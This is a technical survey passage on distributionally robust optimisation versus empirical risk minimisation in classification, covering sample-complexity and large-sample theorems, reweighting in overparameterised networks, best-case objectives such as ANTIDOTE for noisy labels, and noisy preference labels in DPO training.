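In *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) consider the case where the goal is a low worst-case error rate around the true distribution P. ERM minimises the worst case on the sample, but another method might come closer to the best worst case on P. They study the Cressie–Read divergences, a family of f-divergences with an order k, which includes the chi-squared divergence at k = 2 and approaches KL as k falls to 1. For every k above 1, they prove that no method can succeed on every data distribution with fewer examples than ERM needs, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

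Robustness nevertheless makes the target harder to reach. For the chi-squared divergence with radius ρ, a classifier with true error rate p has a worst-case error rate of

p + √(2ρp(1 − p))

until this reaches 1. With ρ = 0.05, a worst case of 10% requires a true error rate of 3.9%, and a worst case of 5% requires 1.35%. Halving the worst case therefore means cutting the true error rate by almost two thirds. If some classifier in the set makes no errors, the number of examples needed to bring the worst case below ε grows as 1/ε + ρ/ε², compared with 1/ε for the ordinary error rate.

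KL divergence is not covered, because it inflates rare errors much more than chi-squared divergence does. At a radius of r = 0.05, a worst-case error rate of 1% requires a true error rate of about 0.0025% under KL, or one error in 40,000 photographs, compared with about 0.084% under chi-squared. Aigner-Horev and colleagues suggest that the number of examples needed under KL may grow faster than any power of 1/ε, but they leave the question open.

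The theorem also concerns the hardest data distributions, so another method may still do better on a particular problem. The number of examples it requires is proportional to the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the set of classifiers can label in every possible way. A network that can fit any labels on its n training examples has a VC dimension of at least n, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it.

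### Training on cross-entropy

Neural networks are trained on surrogate losses, which are smoother substitutes for the 0–1 loss, so the equivalence might not hold in practice. Hu and colleagues therefore also study surrogate losses, assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Under these assumptions, they prove that for cross-entropy and other common surrogates, the worst-case objective has a solution that predicts the most likely label for every image. This is the Bayes classifier of the training distribution, which ERM also finds.

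To see why, suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, but the model favours "dog". Its loss is high with probability 0.7 and low with probability 0.3. Swapping the two predicted probabilities makes the high loss less likely than the low one. The worst case depends only on how likely each loss is, so the swap cannot raise it. The theorem requires a differentiable f, which excludes total variation, but the swap argument also holds for the TV objective with a constant L.

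For sampling error, the Bayes classifier is what we want, and the theorem only removes a reason to prefer the robust objective when data are plentiful. The result is less favorable for label noise, because robust training on unlimited noisy data, like ERM, learns the most likely recorded label even if that label is wrong.

The robust model does differ from the ERM model in its confidence. Suppose the KL(Q‖P̂) objective uses cross-entropy loss and a fixed λ = 1 instead of a fixed radius. For the image above, training then amounts to minimising 0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "cat". Both models predict "cat", but the robust model gives it a probability of 0.60, whereas ERM gives the true frequency, 0.70.

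### A steeper loss

With limited data and an ordinary model, the two objectives generally choose different parameters. Hu and colleagues show that the robust solution then also solves ERM with a steeper loss, whose slope is the original loss's slope multiplied by a factor that rises with the original loss. With KL divergence, the factor is proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), with λ taken at the robust solution. For non-convex models, "solution" here means a point where the gradient is zero.

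With two classes, let m be the margin, the score of the recorded label minus the score of the other. Cross-entropy is then ln(1 + e^(−m)), and at λ = 1 its exponential is 1 + e^(−m). Minimising the KL objective is therefore the same as minimising the average of e^(−m), the exponential loss that the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses.

Suppose the model gives a recorded label a probability of 1.8%, so that m = −4. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of this example's loss with respect to the scores is about twice as large as for an example on which the model is undecided. Under the exponential loss, it is about 55 times as large, so if the label is wrong, the robust objective greatly increases the damage.

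The steeper loss is a reasonable surrogate for the 0–1 loss, so training with it targets the same classifier as training with cross-entropy, but changes how much each example counts. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification, the harm from extra sensitivity to outliers outweighs the benefit of robustness.

Their experiments support this for a large radius. They trained linear classifiers with cross-entropy on eight datasets, using KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ 0.5 and 50 random splits into training and test data. The table gives the average test error.

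| Method | blood | adult | fourclass | phishing | 20newsgroups | satimage | letter | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.4% | 15.3% | 24.0% | 6.1% | 28.9% | 25.2% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| KL objective | 26.7% | 15.4% | 25.7% | 6.4% | 30.6% | 30.8% | 15.2% | 11.5% |

ERM had the lower error on every dataset, although on "adult" the difference is within the variation between splits. The largest gap was 5.6 points on "satimage", a set of satellite images. The robust models did have the lowest worst-case loss when Hu and colleagues measured it with cross-entropy, so poor optimisation does not explain the gap. Bennouna and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show a milder mismatch between loss and error, with a lower test loss and almost no change in error.

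A radius of 0.5 is ten times the smallest positive radius in those CIFAR-10 experiments, and it adds roughly one standard deviation of the loss to the objective. Hu and colleagues chose it to prepare for a real change between training and test data, and they kept it fixed regardless of the number of examples. Their results are therefore weak evidence against a small radius meant only to account for sampling error.

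They also show that the equivalence fails if the adversary can reweight only whole groups of examples, such as classes, because the worst case then no longer depends on the overall error rate alone. On the "blood" dataset, training against such an adversary lowered the worst-case error over class proportions from 62.3% to 36.7%, but raised ordinary error from 22.4% to 33.4%. This trade-off makes sense for someone who expects the class proportions to change, but not for someone whose only problem is a small sample.

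A newer guarantee for the ordinary loss does not show that robust training gives a better classifier. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, bound the average loss of the model that minimises a Cressie–Read objective. With the chi-squared divergence, unlimited data and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is √(1 + 2ρ) times the square root of the lowest achievable loss. If the best model has a loss of 0.05 and ρ = 0.05, the bound is 0.23, which allows the robust model's loss to be more than four times the best model's. The bound tightens as k grows, because the set of distributions shrinks towards P.

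### When data are plentiful

The results so far leave open whether robust training helps when the training loss is also the loss that matters. Lam compares each method's excess risk over the best model and shows that, by this measure, robust training cannot help once data are plentiful. The theorem assumes independent examples from P, a fixed number of parameters, a smooth risk and a radius that shrinks to zero as n grows.

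One parameter is enough to see the argument. Near its minimum at θ*, the risk is approximately a parabola. Sampling error moves the ERM solution away from θ* by about Y/√n, where Y is a normal random variable with mean zero. The robust objective adds a systematic shift of a/√n, so apart from a constant factor,

ERM excess risk ≈ Y²/n

robust excess risk ≈ (Y + a)²/n

The shift helps when it opposes the sampling error and hurts when it adds to it. Both cases are equally likely, but the harm is larger than the benefit because the risk rises faster further from its minimum. If Y has a standard deviation of 1 and a = 0.5, the robust solution is better in 40% of samples, but its average excess risk is 25% higher.

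Lam proves that, for any measure of dissatisfaction that rises with excess risk at a constant or increasing rate, ERM's expected dissatisfaction is no higher than the robust method's, up to terms that become negligible as n grows. Economists call this second-order stochastic dominance. ERM is therefore at least as good even for people who especially dislike bad outcomes, whom one might expect to prefer a robust method.

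For a KL ball in either direction, with Q restricted to the training examples, the shift is proportional to √r. A radius proportional to 1/n, the usual choice for a confidence interval, produces a shift of the same order as the sampling error. A radius that shrinks faster makes no difference in the limit, and one that shrinks more slowly gives a strictly worse rate. The shift also depends on the covariance between the loss and its gradient at θ*. If that covariance is zero, the leading shift disappears and the theorem does not determine which method is better.

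This is compatible with the well-known result that ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, can always beat ordinary least squares with the right penalty. A well-chosen penalty lowers the average excess risk by an amount proportional to 1/n², while the excess risk itself is proportional to 1/n. With a fixed number of parameters, the relative advantage therefore vanishes as the sample size n grows.

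The theorem does not cover small samples, because terms that become negligible for large n can determine which method performs better when n is small. Lam mentions inventory problems in which a method called operational statistics beats ERM at every sample size and for every value of the unknown parameter. The theorem also does not cover high-dimensional models, because it assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as n grows. A neural network usually has more parameters than training examples, so the approximation used in the argument does not apply to it.

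A risk with a sharp minimum is another exception. ERM's excess risk may then fall only as 1/√n, and a variance penalty can improve the rate, as in the median problem of Duchi and Namkoong. Lam's result for divergence balls does not cover total variation, because the proof requires a smooth f and total variation's f has a kink at 1.

Lam's theorem concerns risk under the distribution that produced the training data. If that distribution includes wrong labels, moving the classifier away from the optimum for that distribution may move it towards the optimum for correctly labelled data. The theorem therefore does not rule out the gain that Bennouna and colleagues found for the TV objective on flipped labels, but it gives no reason to expect one.

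### Networks that fit every example

Modern networks can often bring the loss on every training example close to zero, and reweighting then has little left to act on.

Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, start from the fact that, under mild technical conditions, any local minimum of a worst-case objective is a point where the average loss under some fixed mixture of the distributions in the set has zero gradient. Otherwise, a small change to the parameters could lower the loss under all the distributions at once, and so lower the worst case. When the loss is convex, the robust model therefore also minimises an ordinary weighted average of the losses under these distributions. The robust objective is a way of choosing the weights, and its usefulness depends on whether those weights suit the problem.

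Once every training loss is near zero, many models each minimise every weighted average of the losses. Explicit regularisation and the training procedure then determine which one is learned. Słowik and Bottou use this to explain experiments in which reweighting did not lower the average test error of large networks.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, work out which model training selects. Their analysis covers any method that gives each example a weight at every step, including weights that change as the losses change. Consider a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error by gradient descent:

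1. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector xᵢ.
2. Whatever the weights, every step therefore adds a combination of the n input vectors to the starting parameters.
3. If these vectors are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all n labels.
4. Every weighting that drives the training loss to zero must end at that one solution, and so must ERM.

One test of this used six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), a method with fixed class weights, and a method that kept increasing the weight of the class it performed worse on all converged to the same parameters.

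Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions of reweighted and ERM neural networks become the same as the networks get wider. The result requires a small learning rate, training until convergence and weights that settle at positive values. KL weights with a fixed λ meet the last condition when all losses go to zero, because exp(ℓ/λ) then approaches 1 for every example.

With cross-entropy the parameters never converge, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. For linear models, their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest minimum margin, again whatever the weights. Doubling an example's weight has the same effect on e^(−m) as reducing its margin m by ln 2, about 0.69. This shift matters early in training but becomes negligible as the margins grow without limit.

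Regularisation can restore the effect of the weights, but only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues show that if the regularised training loss stays below ε, a wide network's predictions under squared error differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε. On the six digits, all three methods reached the same solution with a weak penalty on the parameters. When the penalty was a hundred times as strong, they reached different solutions and the training loss no longer fell to zero.

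Other remedies change the loss or the data. Zhai and colleagues point to later work on linear classifiers that replaces the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a polynomial one. If the tail is 1/m for margin m, doubling an example's weight has the same effect on its loss as halving its margin, however large the margin. Data augmentation can also help. Słowik and Bottou treat regularisation as replacing each training image with a cloud of similar images. If the network cannot fit every image in the cloud, the losses stay above zero and the weights still matter.

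These theorems describe idealised networks. Real networks learn features in ways that the very wide limit leaves out, and people often stop training before convergence. Early stopping lets some reweighting methods beat ERM on easy tasks, though Zhai and colleagues note that the gains have mostly been small in realistic tests with distribution shift. The theorems also do not apply to the full HR objective, because it changes the training images as well as their weights.

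### What the bound is still good for

Defenders of robust training can reply that it has aims besides a lower average loss, such as lower variance. Gotoh and colleagues found that a small amount of robustness reduces variance while barely worsening the mean. Lam objects that this variance is the variation in loss from one test case to the next. Someone who uses a model on 10,000 cases cares mostly about the average loss, whose standard deviation is only a hundredth of a single loss's. If individual large losses matter more than their size suggests, the loss function should already reflect this.

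The objection is persuasive for a company that classifies millions of photographs, but less so for a patient who receives one diagnosis. A separate question is whether robust training makes the true risk vary less between training samples. Lam's theorem rules out this advantage only when data are plentiful, so it is compatible with the steadier test loss that Bennouna and colleagues found on small subsets of CIFAR-10.

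A second aim is to know how well the model will perform. *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* (2016) describes a robust objective designed to give calibrated confidence intervals on performance. Such an interval is useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use. The interval is for average loss, though, and does not make the model's predicted probabilities more accurate. In the cat example, the robust model's predicted probability of 0.60 was further from the true frequency than ERM's 0.70.

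If the bound holds for all θ at once, we can also obtain it without robust training, by training with ERM and then evaluating the robust objective at the ERM solution. Robust training gives the lowest guaranteed loss, which is the right goal when a regulator or customer will hold someone to the guarantee.

The strongest theoretical reply repairs the faulty inference from the start of this section. Zeng and Lam (2022), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the robust model with the best possible model θ* instead of with the ERM model. If the ball contains P, then

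R(θ_robust) − R(θ*) ≤ B(θ_robust) − R(θ*) ≤ B(θ*) − R(θ*)

The excess risk is therefore at most the gap between the bound and the true risk for the best model alone. For classifiers A and B, the KL(Q‖P̂) bound on B is 14.8% and its true error is 7%, so the chosen classifier can be at most 7.8 points worse than B. It is in fact 2 points worse. (This calculation needs only the validity of the bounds, even if the ball does not contain P.)

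No other model appears in the final expression. The usual analysis of ERM has to bound the difference between training and true loss for every model that ERM might choose, so its bound grows with the complexity of the set. Here, the bound stays the same however many bad models are added. A network that memorises its sample may have zero training loss, but its robust objective must still be at least its true risk.

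The argument needs a ball that contains P without being too large, which KL and TV balls around P̂ cannot provide for continuous images. Zeng and Lam use the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the averages of any one function under two distributions. The function must come from a class of smooth functions, which a chosen similarity measure called a kernel defines. With a suitable radius, the excess risk is at most

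(2KM/√n)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. K is a constant of the kernel, and M measures how rough the best model's loss is as a function of the example. With K = M = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.069. For a neural network, M is unknown and may be enormous. Like the other upper bounds, this one also does not prove that ERM does worse.

Finally, in some tasks the training loss is the true cost. A shop that orders too much stock loses money on every unsold item, and that amount can serve as its training loss. The equivalence for error rates then does not apply, and two decisions with the same average cost can have very different worst cases. Lam's theorem still favours ERM once data are plentiful, so the case for robustness is stronger when the sample is small or the cost has a sharp minimum. Hu and colleagues accept that a steeper loss can make a regression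 model more robust when that loss is also used to evaluate the model, but they warn that a few outliers can still dominate training, so users must take extra care to remove them first.

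## Whether suspicious examples should count for more or less

Worst-case training gives extra weight to examples with high losses, and a wrong label usually causes a high loss until the network memorises it. When many labels are wrong, it therefore seems better to give high-loss examples less weight. One group of methods does this by using the best case in the ambiguity set instead of the worst. Reported gains on mislabelled images are large, but these methods give no upper bound on the loss and can discard rare, correct examples along with mislabelled ones.

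### The best case over the same ball

The favourable objective is the lowest average loss over the ambiguity set, so training solves

min over θ of [ min over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ]

For the ball KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r, the derivation of the worst case carries over with the signs reversed. The best-case weights are proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/λ), and the dual is

min over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = max over λ > 0 of { −λr − λ ln[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−ℓᵢ/λ)] }

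For the ten training losses at λ = 1, the best case lowers the mislabelled photograph's weight from 0.10 to 0.017. The best-case weights correspond to a radius of 0.063 and give an average loss of 0.16, close to the 0.14 that the photographs would have with the label corrected. The worst case at the same radius raises the mislabelled photograph's weight to 0.22 and gives an average loss of 0.56. The best case also lowers the weight of the photograph with a loss of 0.5, which is correctly labelled but a little harder than the rest, from 0.10 to 0.076.

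A low value of the favourable objective does not guarantee a low clean loss. If the ball contains the clean distribution, the best-case loss is at most the clean loss, so training minimises a lower bound. The value may be low because the model is good, or because Q leaves out the examples the model gets wrong. Optimisation is also harder, because a minimum of convex functions is generally not convex. Training can converge to a model and a set of weights that are each optimal given the other, even though a better pair exists.

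With cross-entropy and a fixed λ, exp(−ℓ/λ) equals p^(1/λ), where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label. Minimising the favourable objective therefore means maximising the average of p^(1/λ) over the training set. For λ above 1, this is equivalent to minimising generalised cross-entropy. At λ = 1, it means maximising the average probability of the recorded labels, which is equivalent to minimising mean absolute error. The worst-case objective at λ = 1 leads to the exponential loss when there are two classes.

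Taking the best case makes sampling error more harmful. In the earlier example of a steady classifier and a slightly worse, erratic one, ERM picked the erratic one in 33% of samples and the KL objective with r = 0.005 picked it in 13%. The favourable objective with the same radius picked it in 79%, because it rewards variance.

### When the best case recovers the true labels

In *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, Birrell and Ebrahimi turn the favourable objective into a training method called ANTIDOTE. They prove that, with unlimited data, its only solution is the classifier that gives every image its true label. The theorem assumes the following:

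- Every image has one correct label, and the recorded label is wrong with the same probability η for every image.
- For each image, every wrong label is less likely than the correct one. This is automatic if η is below one half.
- Some model in the family gives every correct label a probability of 1.
- The loss is zero only when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1, and it satisfies a mild continuity condition.
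- The function f that defines the divergence is strictly convex and meets two finiteness conditions. KL qualifies but total variation does not.

The radius must also match the noise rate η. For KL, the radius is ln(1/(1 − η)), the divergence of the clean distribution from the noisy one.

Suppose a classifier always gives its predicted label a probability of 1 and agrees with a share a of the recorded labels. Its favourable KL objective is zero if Q can drop every disagreement. The smallest divergence that allows this is ln(1/a), which Q achieves if it keeps the relative weights of the remaining examples. The objective is therefore zero exactly when a is at least e^(−r), which equals 1 − η at the prescribed radius. Under these assumptions, the true classifier agrees with exactly that share of the labels, while any classifier that makes mistakes agrees with fewer and so cannot reach zero.

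The theorem is weaker than it seems, because under the same assumptions ERM with an unrestricted model also predicts the true label for every image. ERM gives that label a probability of 1 − η and ANTIDOTE gives it a probability of 1, so in this idealised setting ANTIDOTE improves confidence but not accuracy. On a finite sample, the favourable objective is zero at any radius for a network that has memorised every recorded label. If ANTIDOTE produces better networks in practice, it must do so by changing training before memorisation is complete.

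The radius has a simple interpretation. If s is the largest share of the examples that Q can ignore, then

r = ln(1/(1 − s))

Q can ignore this many examples only if it weights the rest equally. Unequal weights use up part of the budget, so Birrell and Ebrahimi treat the formula as a starting point for tuning. If the radius is too large, however, less accurate classifiers can also reach zero. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, the formula gives a radius of 0.223. At r = 0.27, the threshold for agreement falls from 80% to 76%, which a classifier that is wrong on nearly 5% of images can meet.

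A second theorem lets the noise rate vary between images, provided the probability of a correct label never falls below some positive value. The true classifier is then a solution when the radius is large enough, but there may be others. In the earlier example, where 60% of dog labels flip and no cat labels do, the true classifier agrees with 70% of the recorded labels. A useless classifier that calls every image a cat agrees with 80%, so it is also a solution at any radius where the true classifier is one.

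### ANTIDOTE on CIFAR-10

ANTIDOTE computes λ separately for each minibatch and then takes an ordinary gradient step with the resulting weights. Training for 120 passes through CIFAR-10 took 3 minutes 52 seconds, only slightly longer than the 3 minutes 36 seconds for cross-entropy. Birrell and Ebrahimi compared ANTIDOTE with 15 other losses on an eight-layer convolutional network, taking the other losses' results from earlier work. The table gives accuracy after the last pass, averaged over three runs.

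| Loss | Correct labels | 40% symmetric noise | 80% symmetric noise | 40% class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.5% | 58.5% | 19.0% | 75.3% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.4% | 82.2% | 25.8% | 74.0% |
| LDR-KL (worst case over classes) | 91.4% | 85.5% | 34.8% | 77.7% |
| Best of the 15 other losses | 91.4% | 86.2% | 59.0% | 79.4% |
| ANTIDOTE | 91.9% | 87.7% | 60.7% | 84.6% |

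ANTIDOTE had the highest accuracy in every column, leading the best alternative by 1.6 points at 40% symmetric noise and by 5.2 points with class-dependent noise. The class-dependent noise swaps cat and dog labels and relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as aeroplanes and deer as horses. It affects only five of the ten classes, so about 20% of all labels are wrong if the 40% rate applies within those classes, as is usual in this benchmark.

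Generalised cross-entropy is the favourable objective with a fixed λ, here about 1.4, yet ANTIDOTE was 35 points better at 80% noise. Taking the best case therefore cannot fully explain ANTIDOTE's performance. ANTIDOTE also adapts λ to the spread of losses in each batch and keeps the average weight at 1. Without this normalisation, generalised cross-entropy shrinks every example's gradient to about a fifth of its size under cross-entropy when an untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. This may slow learning at the start.

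Tuning may account for part of the advantage. Birrell and Ebrahimi chose a different radius for each noise rate, whereas LDR-KL had one setting for all the CIFAR-10 tests. The chosen radii were close to the formula but always above it:

| Symmetric noise rate | ln(1/(1 − η)) | Radius used on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 1.62 |

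At 20% noise, accuracy ranged from 85.1% to 90.3% across the nine radii tested. A version that learns the radius during training, with a penalty for ignoring many examples, kept most of the advantage. It reached 87.6% with 40% symmetric noise and 83.0% with 40% class-dependent noise. The strength of the penalty still varied between noise rates, but it took fewer distinct values than the radius.

Measuring accuracy after the last pass also exaggerates the benefit over cross-entropy, which by then has memorised many wrong labels. For CIFAR-100N, which has human labelling errors, Birrell and Ebrahimi instead report accuracy at each method's best pass. Cross-entropy reached 55.5%, ANTIDOTE 62.2% and the best competing loss 61.8%. On WebVision, again measured after the last pass, ANTIDOTE reached 72.1% and LDR-KL 69.6%.

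None of the baselines was a worst-case KL or TV objective over examples. Birrell and Ebrahimi argue from the weights that such objectives would do badly, because reversing the sign in exp(−ℓ/λ) concentrates training on mislabeled examples. The argument is plausible for KL. But the TV objective also gives more weight to the hardest example in each batch, and Bennouna and colleagues found that it lowered the error rate on flipped labels by 3.5 percentage points compared with ERM. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on the same network and data.

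### Removing, tilting and trimming

ANTIDOTE's KL version lowers the weight of a suspicious example but never quite to zero. Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, use total variation instead, and their method removes examples outright. It replaces the radius with a price γ for moving weight between training examples:

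min over θ and Q of { E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] + γ · TV(Q, P̂) }

Moving a unit of weight from one example to an example with the lowest loss reduces the weighted loss by the difference between their losses, but adds γ to the penalty. The best Q therefore moves all the weight from every example whose loss is more than γ above the lowest to the examples with the lowest loss. All other examples keep a weight of 1/n.

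For the ten training losses, γ = 1 removes the mislabelled photograph and keeps the one with a loss of 0.5. Setting γ = 0.3 removes both, and any value above 1.9 removes neither. Given an estimate of the noise rate, one can set γ so that the share of examples above the cut-off matches it. Training alternates between updating the model with fixed weights and recomputing the weights for the whole dataset, so a removed example can return if its loss falls. Chen and colleagues report that the set of removed examples stabilised during training.

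Tilted losses put the best case, the ordinary average and the worst case on one scale. Tilted ERM, which Li, Beirami and co-workers introduced in 2021, minimises

(1/t) ln[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(tℓᵢ) ]

A positive t raises the weight of high-loss examples, a negative t lowers it, and the limit as t approaches zero is ERM. For the ten losses, the values are 0.58 at t = 1, 0.33 at t = 0 and 0.23 at t = −1. Hanselle and colleagues point out that this is the KL dual, with t = 1/λ for the worst case and t = −1/λ for the best case. The dual's remaining term, λr, does not depend on the model when λ is fixed.

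DORO, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines the two directions. It first trims a chosen share of the examples, those with the highest losses, on the assumption that they are outliers, and then takes the worst case over the rest. The table compares these methods on the ten training losses. The KL rows, including the one after trimming, use the constraint KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r with r = 0.063.

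| Objective | Each photograph with loss 0.1 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 2.0 (wrong label) | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, worst case | 0.085 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| KL, best case | 0.113 | 0.076 | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| Rockafellian relaxation, γ = 1 | 0.113 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Trim one tenth, then KL worst case | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.19 |

Trimming first works well here because the wrong label drops out and the hardest correctly labelled photograph gets more than twice its usual weight. This depends on trimming the right number of examples. If the trimmed share is too small, the worst case concentrates on the wrong labels that remain, and if it is too large, trimming also removes the hardest correct examples.

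Hanselle and colleagues classify many robust training methods, including tilted ERM, by three choices: the distribution at the centre of the ambiguity set, the distance and radius that define the set, and the rule for picking a distribution from it. Label smoothing changes only the centre. Distributionally robust optimisation and distributionally favourable optimisation, Jiang and Xie's 2024 name for the best-case approach, differ only in the rule. The rule can vary between parts of the problem, so a method may use the worst case for changes to the images and the best case for the labels.

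### An adversary who has already moved

One reason to choose the best case or the worst is whether the adversary acts before or after training. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), Blanchet and colleagues describe both fields as games between a statistician and an adversary. In distributionally robust optimisation, the adversary changes the environment after training, so the statistician has to prepare for the worst. In robust statistics, the adversary corrupts the data before training. The corrupted data still contain information about the true distribution, so the statistician can try to find and undo the corruption. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) likewise concludes that when contamination comes before the decision, cleaning the data means minimising over both the model and the distribution.

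Optimal transport allows more kinds of correction than reweighting. In the transport ball that Chen and colleagues consider, a mislabelled example can lose its weight, get a corrected label or become a different example. They prove that reweighting alone comes close to the best case over this ball when there are many examples and the weights need not sum to one. Their method requires the weights to sum to one, so it is less optimistic.

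On this view, training should use the best case to handle wrong training labels and the worst case to handle changes to test images. Chen and colleagues also have a version that does both, changing each training image slightly in the direction that raises the loss while still removing examples whose losses are too high.

However, Bennouna and Van Parys also assume that the corruption happens before training, yet they take the worst case because they want an upper bound on the loss, so the order of events does not settle the question. As described in the section on the TV objective, they reply to the optimists that one can identify outliers only under some assumption about the clean distribution, and they make none.

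The ANTIDOTE theorem is consistent with this reply because it makes such an assumption, namely that some model can predict every clean label with certainty and that the noise affects all images equally. A label that contradicts this perfect classifier must then be wrong. When experts disagree about the right label, or no model in the family can learn some kinds of image, a high loss is much weaker evidence that the label is wrong.

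### A rare breed and a batch of wrong labels

Suppose two training sets each contain 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs. In both, the model has a loss of 0.1 on each of 900 photographs and 2.0 on each of the other 100. In the first set, those 100 are correctly labelled cats of a hairless breed, which the model mistakes for dogs. In the second, they are ordinary cats that an annotator labelled as dogs. The losses are identical, so any method that sets weights from the losses alone must give those 100 photographs the same weights in both sets.

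| Objective | Weight on the 100 high-loss photographs | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|
| KL worst case, λ = 1 | 43% | 0.91 |
| ERM | 10% | 0.29 |
| KL best case, λ = 1 | 1.6% | 0.13 |

The true average loss on the first set is 0.29, because every label is correct. On the second set it is about 0.10, because the model assigns a probability of 0.86 to the correct label of each mislabelled cat. The best case understates the loss on the first set by more than half. The worst case is an upper bound for both sets, but it is nine times too high for the second.

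In training on the first set, the worst case concentrates its weight on the photographs that the model still has to learn, and the best case gives them almost no weight. A model that never learns to recognize hairless cats gets every one of them wrong and has an error rate of 10% on similar data. On the second set, the worst case puts 43% of its weight on examples that teach the model to call cats dogs, while the best case is close to training on clean data.

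If half of the 100 photographs are hairless cats and half are mislabelled, neither raising nor lowering the weight of all 100 is right for both halves. Trimming does not help either. Removing 5% of the data, which matches the number of wrong labels, means choosing 50 of 100 photographs with equal losses. On average, 25 wrong labels remain, and the worst case then raises their weight together with that of the remaining hairless cats.

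The two kinds of photograph may separate as training continues. Hairless cats resemble one another, so learning to recognise some of them lowers the loss on the rest. Mislabelled cats resemble the many correctly labelled ones, so their losses tend to stay high until the network memorises them individually. Birrell and Ebrahimi observed a similar separation on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong. Between 50 and 200 passes, the losses on wrong labels mostly moved beyond the point at which a version of ANTIDOTE ignores them. However, those errors were spread evenly over all the classes, and the experiment had no rare subgroup. If a breed gets only 1.6% of the weight from the start, its loss may never fall enough for its weight to recover.

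Information beyond the losses can resolve the ambiguity. A second annotator could check a sample of the high-loss photographs. Subgroup labels also help, because the adversary can then reweight whole groups by their average losses, which a few wrong labels barely affect. Hanselle and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the smallest group, waterbirds on land backgrounds, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Compared with ERM, their best setting raised worst-group accuracy from 76.6% to 82.4% and average accuracy from 91.0% to 93.3%. Putting all the weight on the worst group in each minibatch raised worst-group accuracy less, to 79.7%. The smallest group is missing from about a fifth of minibatches of 128, and the weight then goes to another group.

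Without group labels, Hanselle and colleagues used validation to choose whether to raise or lower the weight of high-loss examples, because such an example "may be mislabeled or merely rare". On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, they tested 16 combinations of methods that included KL reweighting, and raising the weight gave the lowest validation cross-entropy in all 16.

That result does not show what validation would select when labels are wrong. Hanselle and colleagues set each method's range of strengths using tests with correct labels and with 25% label noise. The strongest reduction in weight they kept was equivalent to ignoring about 5% of a batch, whereas ANTIDOTE's best radius at 20% noise lets it ignore 24%. They excluded settings that did badly on correct labels, and they measured cross-entropy on validation labels with the same noise. A model that confidently contradicts wrong labels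 has a high cross-entropy on such data, so this test probably favours weaker reweighting than accuracy on clean labels would.

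## Noisy human preferences in language-model training

Developers commonly train language models on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. A wrong mark acts as a flipped label, so developers again face the choice between raising and lowering the weight of high-loss examples. Dr. DPO lowers the weight of high-loss pairs and KLDPO raises it, although both methods are described as robust over a KL ball.

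### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that needs no separate reward model. It compares the current model π_θ with a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training, and computes a margin for each pair:

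m = β [ ln(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − ln(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and β is a positive constant. The margin is positive if training has made the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The DPO loss is

ℓ = −ln p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

This is cross-entropy with two classes, and p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference. Swapping the two answers changes m to −m and p to 1 − p. If the model gives the truly better answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the label is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. At the start of training, every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69, so the losses do not yet distinguish wrong labels from right ones.

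### Disagreement and error

Annotators often disagree, but not always because one of them is wrong. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed with one another almost 80% of the time on 300 prompts with two answers each. If every pair had one better answer and annotators erred independently, 20% disagreement would mean that each annotator was wrong about 11% of the time. But many pairs have no single better answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements to factors such as length, format, personal taste and whether the model should have refused.

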